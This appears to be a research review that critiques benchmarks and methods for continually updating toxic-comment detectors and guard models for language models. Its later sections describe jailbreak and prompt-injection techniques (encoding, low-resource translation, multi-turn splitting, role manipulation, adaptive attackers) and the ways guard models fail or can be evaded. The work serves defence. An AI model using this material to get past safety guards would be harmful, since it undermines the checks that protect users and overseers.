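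One result weakly suggests that this might happen. A BERT model trained on only 2,584 Authorization comments was 92.66% accurate on that disguise, while no existing detector exceeded 90.03% on the same test comments without any disguise. But the BERT model may just have learned Jigsaw's way of labelling and the even split between the classes. Testing it on disguised comments that hadn't passed through the filter would show which explanation is right.

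Wrong labels in Jigsaw are another problem. If a harmless comment is labelled "toxic", a detector that correctly classifies it as harmless counts as fooled. The filter therefore tends to select mislabelled and borderline comments, which may be one reason even joint training reaches only about 86%.

The nine domains also contain different comments, some of which are easier to classify than others. Before being disguised, the comments chosen for Homoglyph were the easiest for eight of the nine detectors in the 2024 paper. Perspective was 94.28% accurate on these and between 84.85% and 87.94% accurate on the comments chosen for the other disguises. Using the same comments under every disguise would have avoided this difference, but a classifier could then have memorised their labels.

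### Transfer between disguises

Kang and colleagues next trained a separate BERT detector on each disguise and tested it on all nine. Some of the results are:

| Trained on | Insert | Repeat | Remove | Maskword | Authorization | Distract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 50.00% | 83.93% | 50.46% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Insert | 81.22% | 74.11% | 61.67% | 77.90% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
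| Remove | 79.52% | 60.20% | 84.85% | 79.75% | 50.23% | 50.08% |
| Authorization | 50.77% | 53.86% | 70.32% | 55.18% | 92.66% | 89.72% |

The detector trained on repeated letters was about as accurate as guessing on every other disguise, scoring between 50.00% and 50.77%. A score of exactly 50.00% almost certainly means that it gave all 1,294 comments the same verdict. Accuracy is the only metric in either paper, so readers can't tell whether it allowed every comment, which would leave a website unmoderated, or flagged every comment, which would leave the site with none.

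Kang and colleagues overstate results like these when they conclude that detectors can't generalise to unseen disguises. The detector trained on deleted letters scored 79.52% on inserted symbols, less than two points below the detector trained on inserted symbols. Transfer depends on direction, since training on inserted symbols gave only 61.67% on deleted letters.

The benchmark's nine domains vary widely in how similar they are to each other. The clearest divide is between the seven disguises that alter words and the two that put text in front, Authorization and Distract. Detectors trained on either of these two transfer almost perfectly to the other, while detectors trained on altered words score between 50% and 51.3% on both.

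Users can also combine disguises. In a further test, the score of the detector trained on inserted symbols fell from 81.22% to between 72.41% and 75.43% when the comments also had a second change to the letters. But some results are strange. The detector trained on look-alike characters scored 80.22% on comments with both deleted and swapped letters, but only 67.47% on deleted letters alone and 63.91% on swapped letters alone. Perhaps the combined comments were easier because they hadn't passed through the filter.

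### Nine disguises in sequence

In the main experiment, a BERT model was trained on the disguises one after another, in the order of the table below. The results are accuracies at the end of the sequence. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the accuracy of a detector trained only on the tested disguise, and the third gives the accuracy of one trained only on Distract, the last disguise.

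| Disguise | Trained on it alone | Sequential fine-tuning | Trained on Distract alone | EWC | LwF | DynDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 81.22% | 54.25% | 50.77% | 79.21% | 79.68% | 82.53% |
| Repeat | 83.93% | 58.58% | 58.35% | 59.43% | 64.37% | 75.19% |
| Swap | 85.78% | 61.44% | 56.26% | 79.98% | 76.12% | 82.92% |
| Remove | 84.85% | 66.62% | 62.06% | 81.07% | 75.12% | 84.00% |
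| Homoglyph | 80.99% | 55.18% | 51.08% | 77.13% | 75.27% | 79.21% |
| Maskword | 84.08% | 56.88% | 52.94% | 78.98% | 77.67% | 80.06% |
| Abbreviation | 80.45% | 54.10% | 54.87% | 79.37% | 78.67% | 80.29% |
| Authorization | 92.66% | 92.04% | 91.89% | 91.27% | 66.31% | 93.43% |
| Distract | 90.80% | 91.65% | 90.80% | 91.81% | 57.42% | 91.96% |
| Average | 84.97% | 65.64% | 63.22% | 79.81% | 72.29% | 83.29% |

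Joint training on all nine disguises had an average accuracy of 86.35%.

After sequential fine-tuning, accuracy on Insert was 54.25%, compared with 81.22% for a detector trained on Insert alone. Insert came first in the sequence, so the sequential detector's accuracy on it was also roughly 81% after the first round, and the 27-point drop is due to forgetting. Overall, the sequential detector finished only 2.4 points above a detector trained only on Distract, so by these figures the first seven rounds of training had almost no lasting effect.

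DynDetect, the method Kang and colleagues propose, uses the feature replay described in the previous section. They set the number of replay samples to five, compared with 2,584 new comments in each round. DynDetect closed most of the gap to joint training. It also did slightly better on Insert than the detector trained on Insert alone, so training on later disguises may have helped it detect an earlier one.

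The averages obscure different weaknesses in EWC and LwF. EWC averaged 79.81% accuracy but reached only 59.43% on repeated letters, more than 24 points below a detector trained on that disguise alone. A user could get past an EWC-trained filter just by repeating letters. LwF had the opposite problem. It retained a fair amount of what it had learned about altered words but never properly learned the last two disguises, which fits the conflict between distillation and new labels described earlier.

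DynDetect also forgot some of what it had learned. One comment in the Swap domain tells another user not to be stupid, with the letters rearranged to "eb tsupid". DynDetect classified it correctly from the third round, when it trained on swapped letters, through the seventh. It misclassified the comment after the eighth round, when the training comments were disguised with an added introduction instead of altered words.

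### ContiGuard

The ContiGuard system keeps feature replay and adds two components. The first is a set of hints from a language model. For each comment, GPT-4o-mini has to work out how to find the hidden meaning, explain why it chose that procedure, and then state the probable meaning and any signs of toxicity. A BERT model turns both the comment and the hints into features, and the detector combines them:

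f = (x + w · h) / (1 + w)

Here x is the comment's features, h is the hints' features, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how much x and h differ. The comment always counts for at least half.

The second component is meant to make the detector rely on features that separate toxic from acceptable comments. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the probability of each label. A feature that pushes both probabilities in the same direction counts as unhelpful, and training makes the detector neutral towards it. As printed, this method can't work with two labels, because their probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other. Kang and colleagues may have used the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

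Another loss term trains the classifier to give the same label when the sign of every feature is reversed. This is also puzzling, since a linear classifier without a bias could not do this. Its score reverses when the features do. The paper's classifier has two layers, so it can in principle learn to give the same label in both cases.

The ablations, in which Kang and colleagues remove one part at a time, show how much each part contributes. The figures are averages over four orders of the disguises:

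| Version | After the first disguise | After all nine |
|---|---|---|
| ContiGuard | 87.17% | 86.47% |
| Without hints | 83.11% | 81.97% |
| Without the feature-learning component | 86.20% | 85.71% |
| Without stored comments | 87.17% | 84.67% |
| Joint training | 84.14% | 85.88% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.23% | 78.26% |

The hints contribute the most. They add about 4 points after the first disguise, when there is nothing to forget, and 4.5 points at the end. This suggests that they mainly help the detector interpret disguised text rather than prevent forgetting. Stored comments do protect against forgetting, but removing them lowers the score by only 1.8 points.

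Asking GPT-4o-mini for a verdict also can't replace the hints. On its own, GPT-4o-mini was 85.81% accurate on the original comments but only 69.50% on the disguised ones.

The ContiGuard comparison leaves out DynDetect, the group's earlier method. In the 2024 paper, DynDetect averaged 82.90% over the same four orders. That average is higher than those of all the existing continual-learning methods compared with ContiGuard, and slightly higher than that of ContiGuard without hints.

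### Whether ContiGuard really beats joint training

ContiGuard averages 86.47% and joint training 85.88%. Kang and colleagues emphasise that ContiGuard scores higher even though joint training uses all the data at every step. But they describe joint training only as training the detector on all data, and they never mention giving the detector the hints.

Joint training probably didn't use the hints. After the first disguise, joint training and sequential fine-tuning are both ordinary training on one dataset, and they scored 84.14% and 84.23%. At that point, ContiGuard scored 83.11% without hints and 87.17% with them. If joint training had used the hints, it would most likely have started much closer to 87%.

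A fair comparison would give the hints to both ContiGuard and joint training, or to neither. Without hints, ContiGuard is 3.9 points below joint training. No one has tested joint training with hints, so there's no good reason yet to think that learning the disguises one at a time is better than learning them together.

ContiGuard's lead is also small, averaging 0.6 points and falling below 0.05 points in two of the four orders. By the ninth step, joint training has the same data in all four orders, so the order should not affect its accuracy. Its accuracy still varies from 85.51% to 86.31%, a range of 0.8 points, which is larger than ContiGuard's average lead. Kang and colleagues mark ContiGuard's result as statistically significant, but they used a single random seed for all experiments.

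Both systems were also trained and tested on an even split of toxic and acceptable comments. If ContiGuard's errors were evenly divided between the two classes, its false-positive rate would be about 14%. At Jigsaw's original ratio of ten acceptable comments to one toxic one, about six in ten flags would then be wrong. Real comments should be easier to classify than those that survived the filter, so the true share might be much lower, but neither paper reports the numbers needed to calculate it.

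### A test on disguises written by people

In *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) argue that disguises generated by algorithms lack some traits of those written by people. They built a test set of real disguises from social platforms and found that these still worked against BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API.

Kang and colleagues also tested detectors trained on DynEscape on comments from NoisyHate. Most of the continual-learning methods beat 67.2, the best score in the original NoisyHate study, and ContiGuard did best. GPT-4o-mini alone was 80.06% accurate. ContiGuard outperformed it, as did a version of ContiGuard that uses no language model at test time and processes about 220 comments per second.

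The NoisyHate result is encouraging because it means the detectors learned more than the quirks of one program. However, the test isn't fully independent, since the comments in NoisyHate also come from a Jigsaw collection. NoisyHate mixes several kinds of disguise and doesn't present them in sequence, so it tests generalisation rather than forgetting.

ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate when it trained on only 20% to 60% of the DynEscape data. Kang and colleagues attribute this to DynEscape's disguises being more extreme than NoisyHate's, so the model generalises more easily when it trains on less of the data. If so, a higher score on DynEscape doesn't always mean a better filter for real comments, and it would be better to choose the amount of training by testing on real disguises.

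### The changed score for sequential fine-tuning

The two papers report results for the same methods on the same sequence. Most of them are identical, but the score for sequential fine-tuning is not:

| Method | 2024 paper | ContiGuard paper |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 86.35% | 85.63% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 65.64% | 79.49% |
| LFL | 79.48% | 79.48% |
| EWC | 79.81% | 79.81% |
| LwF | 72.29% | 72.29% |
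| EPI | 79.03% | 79.03% |
| CEAR | 81.87% | 82.71% |

LFL penalises differences between the old and new models, EPI trains separate parameters for each domain, and CEAR replays stored examples.

EWC beats sequential fine-tuning by 14.2 points with the 2024 figure for sequential fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 points with the later one. LwF goes from 6.7 points above sequential fine-tuning to 7.2 below it, and EPI from 13.4 above to 0.5 below. Kang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that domain-incremental learning makes detectors robust to changing disguises. In the ContiGuard paper, they write that existing methods are limited and can even do worse than sequential fine-tuning. Both conclusions rest on identical scores for LFL, EWC, LwF and EPI.

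Neither paper explains the change. Both describe a BERT-base model trained with early stopping and the same learning rate and random seed. The 2024 paper specifies 35 epochs (passes over the training data), while the ContiGuard paper gives no number. Shorter training could explain a higher score, since Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network forgot far less after one pass over each set of digits than after five. But a change in training length should have affected the other methods too, unless Kang and colleagues reused those methods' results from the first paper.

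The LFL scores are weak evidence of which figure is more typical. In the ContiGuard paper, LFL and sequential fine-tuning score within 0.7 points of each other in all four orders and rise and fall together, as one would expect if LFL's penalty had hardly any effect. The LFL scores already appear in the 2024 paper, so sequential fine-tuning may normally have scored close to 80% in that setup too, and the 65.64% could come from an unusual run or a mistake. However, 65.64% is also quite plausible given the transfer results, because a detector trained on the last two disguises learns so little about the first seven.

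Repeating sequential fine-tuning with several random seeds would probably settle the question and would take little compute. Until that is done, DynEscape can't show whether simple protection such as EWC is very useful or nearly useless for this kind of classifier. The evidence for DynDetect is somewhat better, because it beats sequential fine-tuning by 17.7 or 3.8 points, depending on which figure is used.

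### Effect of domain order

The papers use four orders for the disguises. The first is the one in the tables above, and the second is its reverse. The third shuffles the disguises within each of three levels (changes to characters, words and whole comments), and the fourth rearranges the levels, for example by starting with added text.

| Method | Original | Reversed | Shuffled within levels | Levels rearranged |
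|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 79.49% | 74.08% | 78.95% | 80.49% |
| EWC | 79.81% | 75.43% | 80.25% | 81.80% |
| LwF | 72.29% | 74.94% | 65.40% | 76.56% |
| EPI | 79.03% | 79.50% | 79.19% | 79.07% |
| SOYO | 80.18% | 79.99% | 80.12% | 79.98% |
| DynDetect | 83.29% | 82.15% | 82.86% | 83.29% |
| ContiGuard | 85.67% | 86.28% | 86.34% | 87.58% |

The figures for sequential fine-tuning are from the ContiGuard paper, since the 2024 paper gives only the one for the original order.

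Domain order matters a lot for methods that keep changing one shared set of weights. Across orders, LwF varies by 11 points and EWC by more than 6. EPI and SOYO, which keep separate parameters for each domain, vary by half a point or less. The order can also change which method looks better, as EWC beats EPI in three of the orders but loses by 4 points in the reversed one.

The benefit of DynDetect's feature term also depends on the order. Removing the term lowers accuracy by 5.5 points in the original order, from 83.29% to 77.82%, but by only 1.1 to 1.5 points in the other three. Testing only the original order would have made the term look about four times as useful as it was in the others.

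Four orders are a small sample of the 362,880 possible with nine disguises, and each result seems to come from a single run, so some of the variation may be due to chance. An operator can't choose the order, because it depends on which disguises users think of next. EPI and SOYO may therefore be more attractive than their averages suggest, since an operator would at least know roughly what accuracy to expect.

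## What changes when the sequence comes from existing datasets or dated traffic?

Kang and colleagues chose DynEscape's disguises, wrote the program that applied them and decided their order. Other researchers take the sequence from existing material, either by training a classifier on one published dataset after another or by sorting real attacks by date. Both approaches are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell why a score has dropped.

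### Hate groups in order of their first tweet

In *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) used tweets that 42 hate groups posted up to 2017. They divided the tweets by ideology into 15 rounds and ordered the rounds by the date of each ideology's first tweet. The classifier has to identify which of the groups seen so far posted each tweet. The list of possible answers grows with each round, so this is class-incremental learning. Every tweet comes from a hate group's account, so the benchmark has no class for acceptable tweets and doesn't test whether a classifier can recognise hate speech.

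The table shows results after all 15 rounds, averaged over the rounds. Micro-F1 is roughly the share of tweets that the classifier attributes to the right group, and macro-F1 gives each group the same weight.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 6.18% | 3.96% |
| EWC | 7.27% | 1.95% |
| GEM | 15.07% | 2.70% |
| Replay of randomly chosen tweets | 15.19% | 3.51% |
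| Qian and colleagues' method | 44.62% | 5.13% |
| Joint training | 38.61% | 3.57% |

A classifier that got every tweet right in the last round and none in the others would average 6.7%, so the sequentially fine-tuned classifier forgot nearly everything from the earlier rounds. EWC hardly helped. Qian and colleagues think this is because the ideologies share little vocabulary, and EWC works best when successive tasks are similar.

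Their own method stores 1,000 tweets and, for each one, the distribution of hidden features the model computed at the time, then penalises later changes to those distributions. It beats joint training on micro-F1, but its macro-F1 is only 5.13%, which probably means it still fails on most groups with few tweets. Its micro-F1 on the first ideology also dropped to almost zero over later rounds.

### 84 tasks from published datasets

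*Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) pools published English datasets into a benchmark meant to cover more than one platform and one definition of hate. The datasets come from eight sources, including Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and the social network Gab. Each task is a yes-or-no question about one label in one dataset, such as whether a comment contains a threat. An earlier preprint of the same title (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the 84 tasks, but its abstract didn't yet quantify the benefit of continual learning.

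The model first trains on 26 tasks from eight of the larger datasets, one task after another. The other 58 tasks test how quickly it adapts to a new task from 16 training examples. More than half of these 58 come from the Dygen dataset, whose general "hate" label is already among the first 26 tasks, so they are only partly new.

Omrani and colleagues order the datasets by publication date and put the labels within each dataset in random order. The first dataset contains Wikipedia comments from 2004 to 2015, and the last contains tweets from 2020 and 2021. But the order of publication reflects how the research developed, which doesn't always match how online abuse changed.

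All the models start from BART, a pretrained language model, and train adapters inside it. The simplest version trains one set of adapters on every task. BiHNet adds a second network that generates the adapters and the final classifying layer for each task. That network's input is a summary of the task, the average embedding of its training texts. BiHNet-Reg adds a penalty on the generated adapters to reduce forgetting, and BiHNet-EWC uses elastic weight consolidation instead.

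Omrani and colleagues ran the sequence in three orders: the original, one that shuffles only the order of the labels within each dataset, and a completely random one. The next table gives the average ROC-AUC on the 26 tasks at the end of training and on the 58 new tasks after adaptation.

| Method | 26 tasks, original | 26 tasks, labels reshuffled | 26 tasks, random | 58 tasks, original | 58 tasks, labels reshuffled | 58 tasks, random |
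|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, sequential | 0.518 | 0.765 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.832 |
| BiHNet, sequential | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.712 | 0.772 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| BiHNet-EWC | 0.676 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.766 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| BiHNet-Reg | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Adapters, joint | 0.873 | – | 0.875 | 0.816 | – | 0.853 |
| BiHNet, joint | 0.834 | – | 0.832 | 0.796 | – | 0.822 |

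### What the gains of 17% and 4% refer to

According to the 2024 paper's abstract, continual learning methods outperform "static approaches" by up to 17% and 4% AUC. These figures match BiHNet-Reg's lead over sequential BiHNet in the original order, which is 17 points on the 26 tasks and between 4 and 5 points on the 58 new ones. "Static" is an odd name for this baseline, because it also trains on one task after another, just without protection against forgetting.

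Joint training is a better example of a static approach. On the first 26 tasks, it beats BiHNet-Reg by 4 points when used with BiHNet and by 8 with ordinary adapters. On the new tasks, BiHNet-Reg is only 0.3 points ahead of jointly trained adapters and 1.3 points ahead of adapters trained on each new task alone, which scored 0.806.

The gains also depend on the order. BiHNet-Reg's lead on the 26 tasks shrinks from 17 points to 4 when only the order of the labels within each dataset changes. In the random order, it scores lowest of the four sequential methods on the new tasks, so the 4% gain becomes a small loss.

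Differences of a few points may not mean much here, because jointly trained adapters score 0.816 on the new tasks in one experiment and 0.853 in the other, even though joint training has no task order. Stability is a better argument for BiHNet-Reg, whose score on the 26 tasks stays between 0.786 and 0.796 in all three orders.

### Forgetting or disagreement over labels

The order of labels within a dataset probably matters so much because the labels contradict each other when a classifier has only one output.

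For example, the last two rounds in the sequence use the same dataset, but the model learns to find offensive tweets in the first and hateful ones in the second. The sequential adapters' ROC-AUC for offensive tweets was 0.977 after the first of these rounds and 0.392 after the second. The test set contains 1,247 offensive tweets and only 170 hateful ones, so at least 1,077 offensive tweets count as negatives under the second label. If the training set is similar, the last round trained the model to classify most offensive tweets as negatives.

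A ROC-AUC below 0.5 is hard to explain as forgetting, because a classifier that could no longer recognize offensive tweets would rank them at random and score about 0.5. The "abusive" label from an older Twitter dataset is a clearer case, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.977 to 0.165 by the end of the sequence. Reversing the classifier's scores would give 0.835, so it still separated abusive tweets from the rest fairly well but ranked them the wrong way round. Perhaps it had learned to treat ordinary swearing as a sign that a tweet isn't hateful.

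Definitions also differ between datasets. In one dataset in the pool, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, a sentence is hate only if it attacks a specific group because of that group's identity. In another, about the 2020 US election, a tweet can be hateful whether it targets a group or an individual. A vicious tweet about one politician could be labeled hateful under the second definition but acceptable under the first. This change in labeling is the real drift that Cossu and colleagues describe.

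The output heads, the final layers that turn features into a verdict, determine whether a model can avoid this conflict. The sequential adapters appear to reuse a single head for all 26 tasks, so they can't give one answer for "offensive" and another for "hateful". The jointly trained adapters have a separate head for each task, and BiHNet generates a head for each task. Both must be given the task each post belongs to, which makes the setting task-incremental. The gap between 0.518 for sequential adapters and 0.873 for joint training therefore partly reflects this extra information.

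Even BiHNet may not fully separate the labels. Omrani and colleagues describe the task summary as an average over a dataset's training texts, so two labels from the same dataset would get nearly the same summary. This would explain BiHNet-Reg's results on three labels from a Reddit dataset. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.613 for abuse directed at a person and from 0.796 to 0.567 for abuse directed at an identity. For abuse directed at an affiliation, the last of the three in the sequence, it fell only from 0.883 to 0.846.

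No one has measured how much of the loss comes from contradictory labels, but the reshuffle gives a rough estimate. The sequential adapters lost 36 points of ROC-AUC before the reshuffle and 12 after it, with the same datasets in the same order. About two thirds of the apparent forgetting therefore depended on how the labels happened to line up, and moving between platforms can't explain that part.

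BiHNet-Reg would also have needed a new threshold after the last round. For offensive tweets, its ROC-AUC fell only from 0.979 to 0.898, but its F1 score fell from 0.815 to 0.143.

### Prompt injections with dates

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected prompt injections from webpages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of which use injections from this traffic. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising the topic or source of attacked pages, a shortcut that Fomin found in other prompt datasets.

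To study changes over time, Chen and colleagues merged injections with the same text and kept the earliest date for each, which left 30,552 distinct injections. They labelled each by attack type, position on the page and the attacker's goal, then counted the combinations that hadn't appeared in any earlier quarter.

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
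| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks keep diversifying. They argue that collecting more injections doesn't explain this, because the number collected per quarter doesn't rise steadily. But the total number of combinations would keep growing even if attackers never changed their behaviour, since a larger collection eventually includes rarer combinations. The number of new combinations per 1,000 injections fell from about 21 in late 2025 to 5 in the most recent quarter.

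The shift in the mix of attacks is better evidence of change. Role manipulation rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while multi-stage chains fell from 27.7% to 24.2%. With thousands of injections in each quarter, the rise in role manipulation is very unlikely to be chance, but it could partly reflect changes in which sites people visited or how the agent flagged pages.

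The way the injections were found also limits what the benchmark can show. A page could enter only if the agent's own classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns, and three language models then had to agree sufficiently that it contained an attack. Unlike DynEscape's filter, which kept the comments that a detector got wrong, this procedure favours attacks that detectors can already recognise, so completely new kinds of attack are the most likely to be missing.

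### From ageing to forgetting

Chen and colleagues point out that the dates can be used to test detectors on attacks observed after a chosen cutoff. For example, a developer could train on the 15,073 distinct injections from 2025, fix the threshold and test on the 15,479 from 2026. Their own results come from a split into 29,500 training and 9,175 test pairs, which they don't describe as chronological. On that split, their text detector reached an F1 score of 98.29 on pages in HTML form, but this doesn't show how well it would detect attacks from a later year.

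In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, so the increase isn't meant to reflect changes in policy.

A test like this measures ageing, meaning how much worse an unchanged detector does on newer attacks. In the matrix R from earlier, ageing appears along a row, where the classifier stays the same and the test period changes:

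ageing after training on period i = R(i, i) − R(i, j), for a later period j

In a results table with a row for each successive version of the detector and a column for each test period, forgetting appears as a drop in performance down a column. A dated collection can measure forgetting only if the developer sets aside some attacks from each period, updates the detector on later periods and then retests it on the earlier attacks that were set aside.

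Piet and colleagues also updated their detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels for the new prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. These figures cover the whole stream, so they don't show whether the latest version still catches the jailbreaks from the first month. Each update adds the new prompts to a growing training set, which makes the method closer to repeated joint training than to sequential fine-tuning.

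### How the three kinds of sequence compare

| | Synthetic disguises | Pooled datasets | Dated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the content | A program alters real comments | Mostly real posts | Real attacks that someone noticed |
| What changes between rounds | Mainly the disguise | Platform, topic, label rules and share of harmful posts | Mix of attacks, sites visited and method of collection |
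| Boundaries between domains | Sharp | Sharp | Arbitrary dates |
| Repeated material | Each comment appears under one disguise | The same posts can return with different labels | The same attack can return for months |

Dated traffic is the most realistic, but it only records what attackers have already done. Chen and colleagues tried the recorded injections on seven browser agents, and at most 4% succeeded against any one agent. When an automated attacker could revise the injections up to 64 times in response to an agent's behaviour, it succeeded on more than 78% of tasks against five of the seven. A detector that catches every recorded attack from 2026 may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

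Pooled datasets give the least control over what causes a drop in performance. In Omrani and colleagues' test sets, the share of positives is 0.2% for "threat" in Civil Comments and 55% for "hate" in Dygen. When a classifier moves between these datasets, the platform, the label definition and the share of positives all change at once.

Dated traffic has a milder version of this problem, because recall can fall just because the mix of attacks changes. If wₜ,ₖ is the share of attack type k in period t and rₖ is the detector's recall on that type, then

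recall in period t = Σₖ wₜ,ₖ · rₖ

Suppose a detector catches 80% of role-manipulation injections and 95% of all others. Given the share of each type in BrowseSafe++, its overall recall would fall from 91.8% in late 2025 to 89.8% in the third quarter of 2026, even though its recall for each type stayed the same. Chen and colleagues label every injection by type, so a developer can report recall for each type and distinguish a change in the mix of types from attacks within a type becoming harder.

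Blurred boundaries tend to make forgetting look milder. Role manipulation appears in both late 2025 and 2026, so a detector trained only on the newer attacks still gets examples of that older type, much as it would with replay. The detector is most likely to forget types that disappear for several months and then return. An average over a quarter could easily hide this forgetting, because those types were rare or absent in the recent data.

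If the same injection appears in both the training and test periods, a detector can catch it by memorising the text. Keeping only the earliest copy prevents this, but it also removes the evidence that old attacks come back, which is the main reason to care whether a detector forgets them. For one of its sources, *JailbreaksOverTime* instead samples each day's jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes on a website that collected them, so a popular one can appear repeatedly. This imitates how jailbreaks spread, but it probably also makes later periods easier for a detector that has already seen the popular ones.

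## What happens when guard models for language models are updated attack by attack?

Piet and colleagues updated their jailbreak detector every week, whether or not a new kind of attack had appeared. An operator can instead wait for a new kind of attack and then train the guard model on it. Each kind of attack is then a domain, and the attackers determine the order in which the domains arrive.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guard models, sorts jailbreaks by how they work. People write some by hand and generate others with an automated search or a second language model. Some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it or translating it into a language that safety training covers poorly. Others spread the request over several turns of conversation. Many of these attacks put a familiar harmful request in a new form.

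### Adapting a guard from one example per attack

The idea of adapting a filter from a few observed attacks goes back at least to Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole class of attacks each one belongs to, instead of trying to build a defence that resists everything.

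Peng and colleagues' benchmark has six attack strategies, and a defence may see as few as one successful example of each. A language model then writes about 1,000 variations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. They compared five ways of using this material, including text-matching rules and a simple classifier on embeddings. Fine-tuning the guard model, Llama Guard 2, worked best. With one example per strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of attacks using unseen variants of the strategies by 93.6%.

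Without the generated variations, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

However, the guard learned all six strategies together, so the experiment can't show whether learning one makes it forget another. The benchmark also doesn't test plain harmful requests, which the guard could recognise before the update. Its harmless prompts are ordinary user queries from WildChat, a public collection, so a guard that flagged everything written in the style of the six attacks, harmful or not, could do very well. WildChat also supplied the harmless training data, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may partly have fitted the guard to that collection.

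### AdaptiveGuard and out-of-distribution detection

*Rapid Response* assumes that a slower check finds successful jailbreaks after they happen. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to make the guard model itself detect new attacks. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service assistant built on a language model.

To show the need for updates, they tested the 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard on 100 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then disguised in three ways. It blocked 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those inside a template of instructions, 20% of those inside computer code and 12% of those in an encoded form.

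AdaptiveGuard is much smaller, a GPT-2 classifier with 137 million parameters. It learned to label prompts from about 19,000 examples, all shorter than 100 characters. To decide whether a prompt x is unlike these, it uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here f(x) is the prompt's features, averaged over its tokens in the second-to-last layer. μ_c is the average of these features for class c (safe or harmful), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the training data. The guard takes the smaller of the two distances and treats the prompt as new if that distance exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues got their best results with a threshold above the distances of 99% of the training prompts.

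The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training prompts vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A prompt 10 units from the average on the first feature alone has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A prompt only 5 units from the average on the second feature alone has a distance of 5.

Yang and colleagues tested this detector on 1,050 disguised harmful prompts, covering ten kinds of attack, and 954 ordinary prompts. Recall was 95.5% and precision 96.8%, which implies that it flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, 10,000 prompts that included ten new attacks would produce about 350 false alarms.

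A flagged prompt triggers an update, but Yang and colleagues don't describe checking whether the prompt is harmful. In their experiments, every prompt used for an update was an attack that the detector had correctly flagged. If a deployed detector were updated on every flagged prompt without this check, each harmless prompt flagged for its unusual format would train it to block that format.

The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

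W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they have far fewer trainable numbers. With the rank of 32 that Yang and colleagues chose, correcting a 768 × 768 matrix takes 49,152 numbers instead of 589,824. This limits how the model can change, but the correction still applies to every prompt, including the old ones.

AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 update steps, each training on one prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of attack. LlamaGuard needed 4 with the same kind of updates. Some attacks took up to 38 steps for AdaptiveGuard and 44 for LlamaGuard. Encoded prompts and prompts in a language with little training data were among those that took longest.

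### Whether AdaptiveGuard forgets

After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% on the 954 ordinary prompts, compared with 80% for the best LlamaGuard version. This difference doesn't measure how much performance either model lost. AdaptiveGuard also had an advantage because it had trained on Aegis, the dataset that supplied the test prompts. Its score moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, which is better evidence against forgetting.

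F1 is a poor choice for this test because 640 of the 954 prompts are harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 80.3%, about the same as LlamaGuard. AdaptiveGuard's 85% could mean that it caught 75% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe ones, or that it caught 95% and wrongly flagged about 58%.

When Yang and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the guard caught 100% of every kind of attack, and its F1 on ordinary prompts was between 80.0% and 80.1% every time. They interpret the lower F1 as forgetting. But by the same arithmetic, a guard that flags everything would get nearly the same scores, so full fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone may have produced a guard that flags almost everything.

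In these main experiments, AdaptiveGuard was also reset to its original weights before each new kind of attack, so it never had to retain what it had learned from one attack while learning the next.

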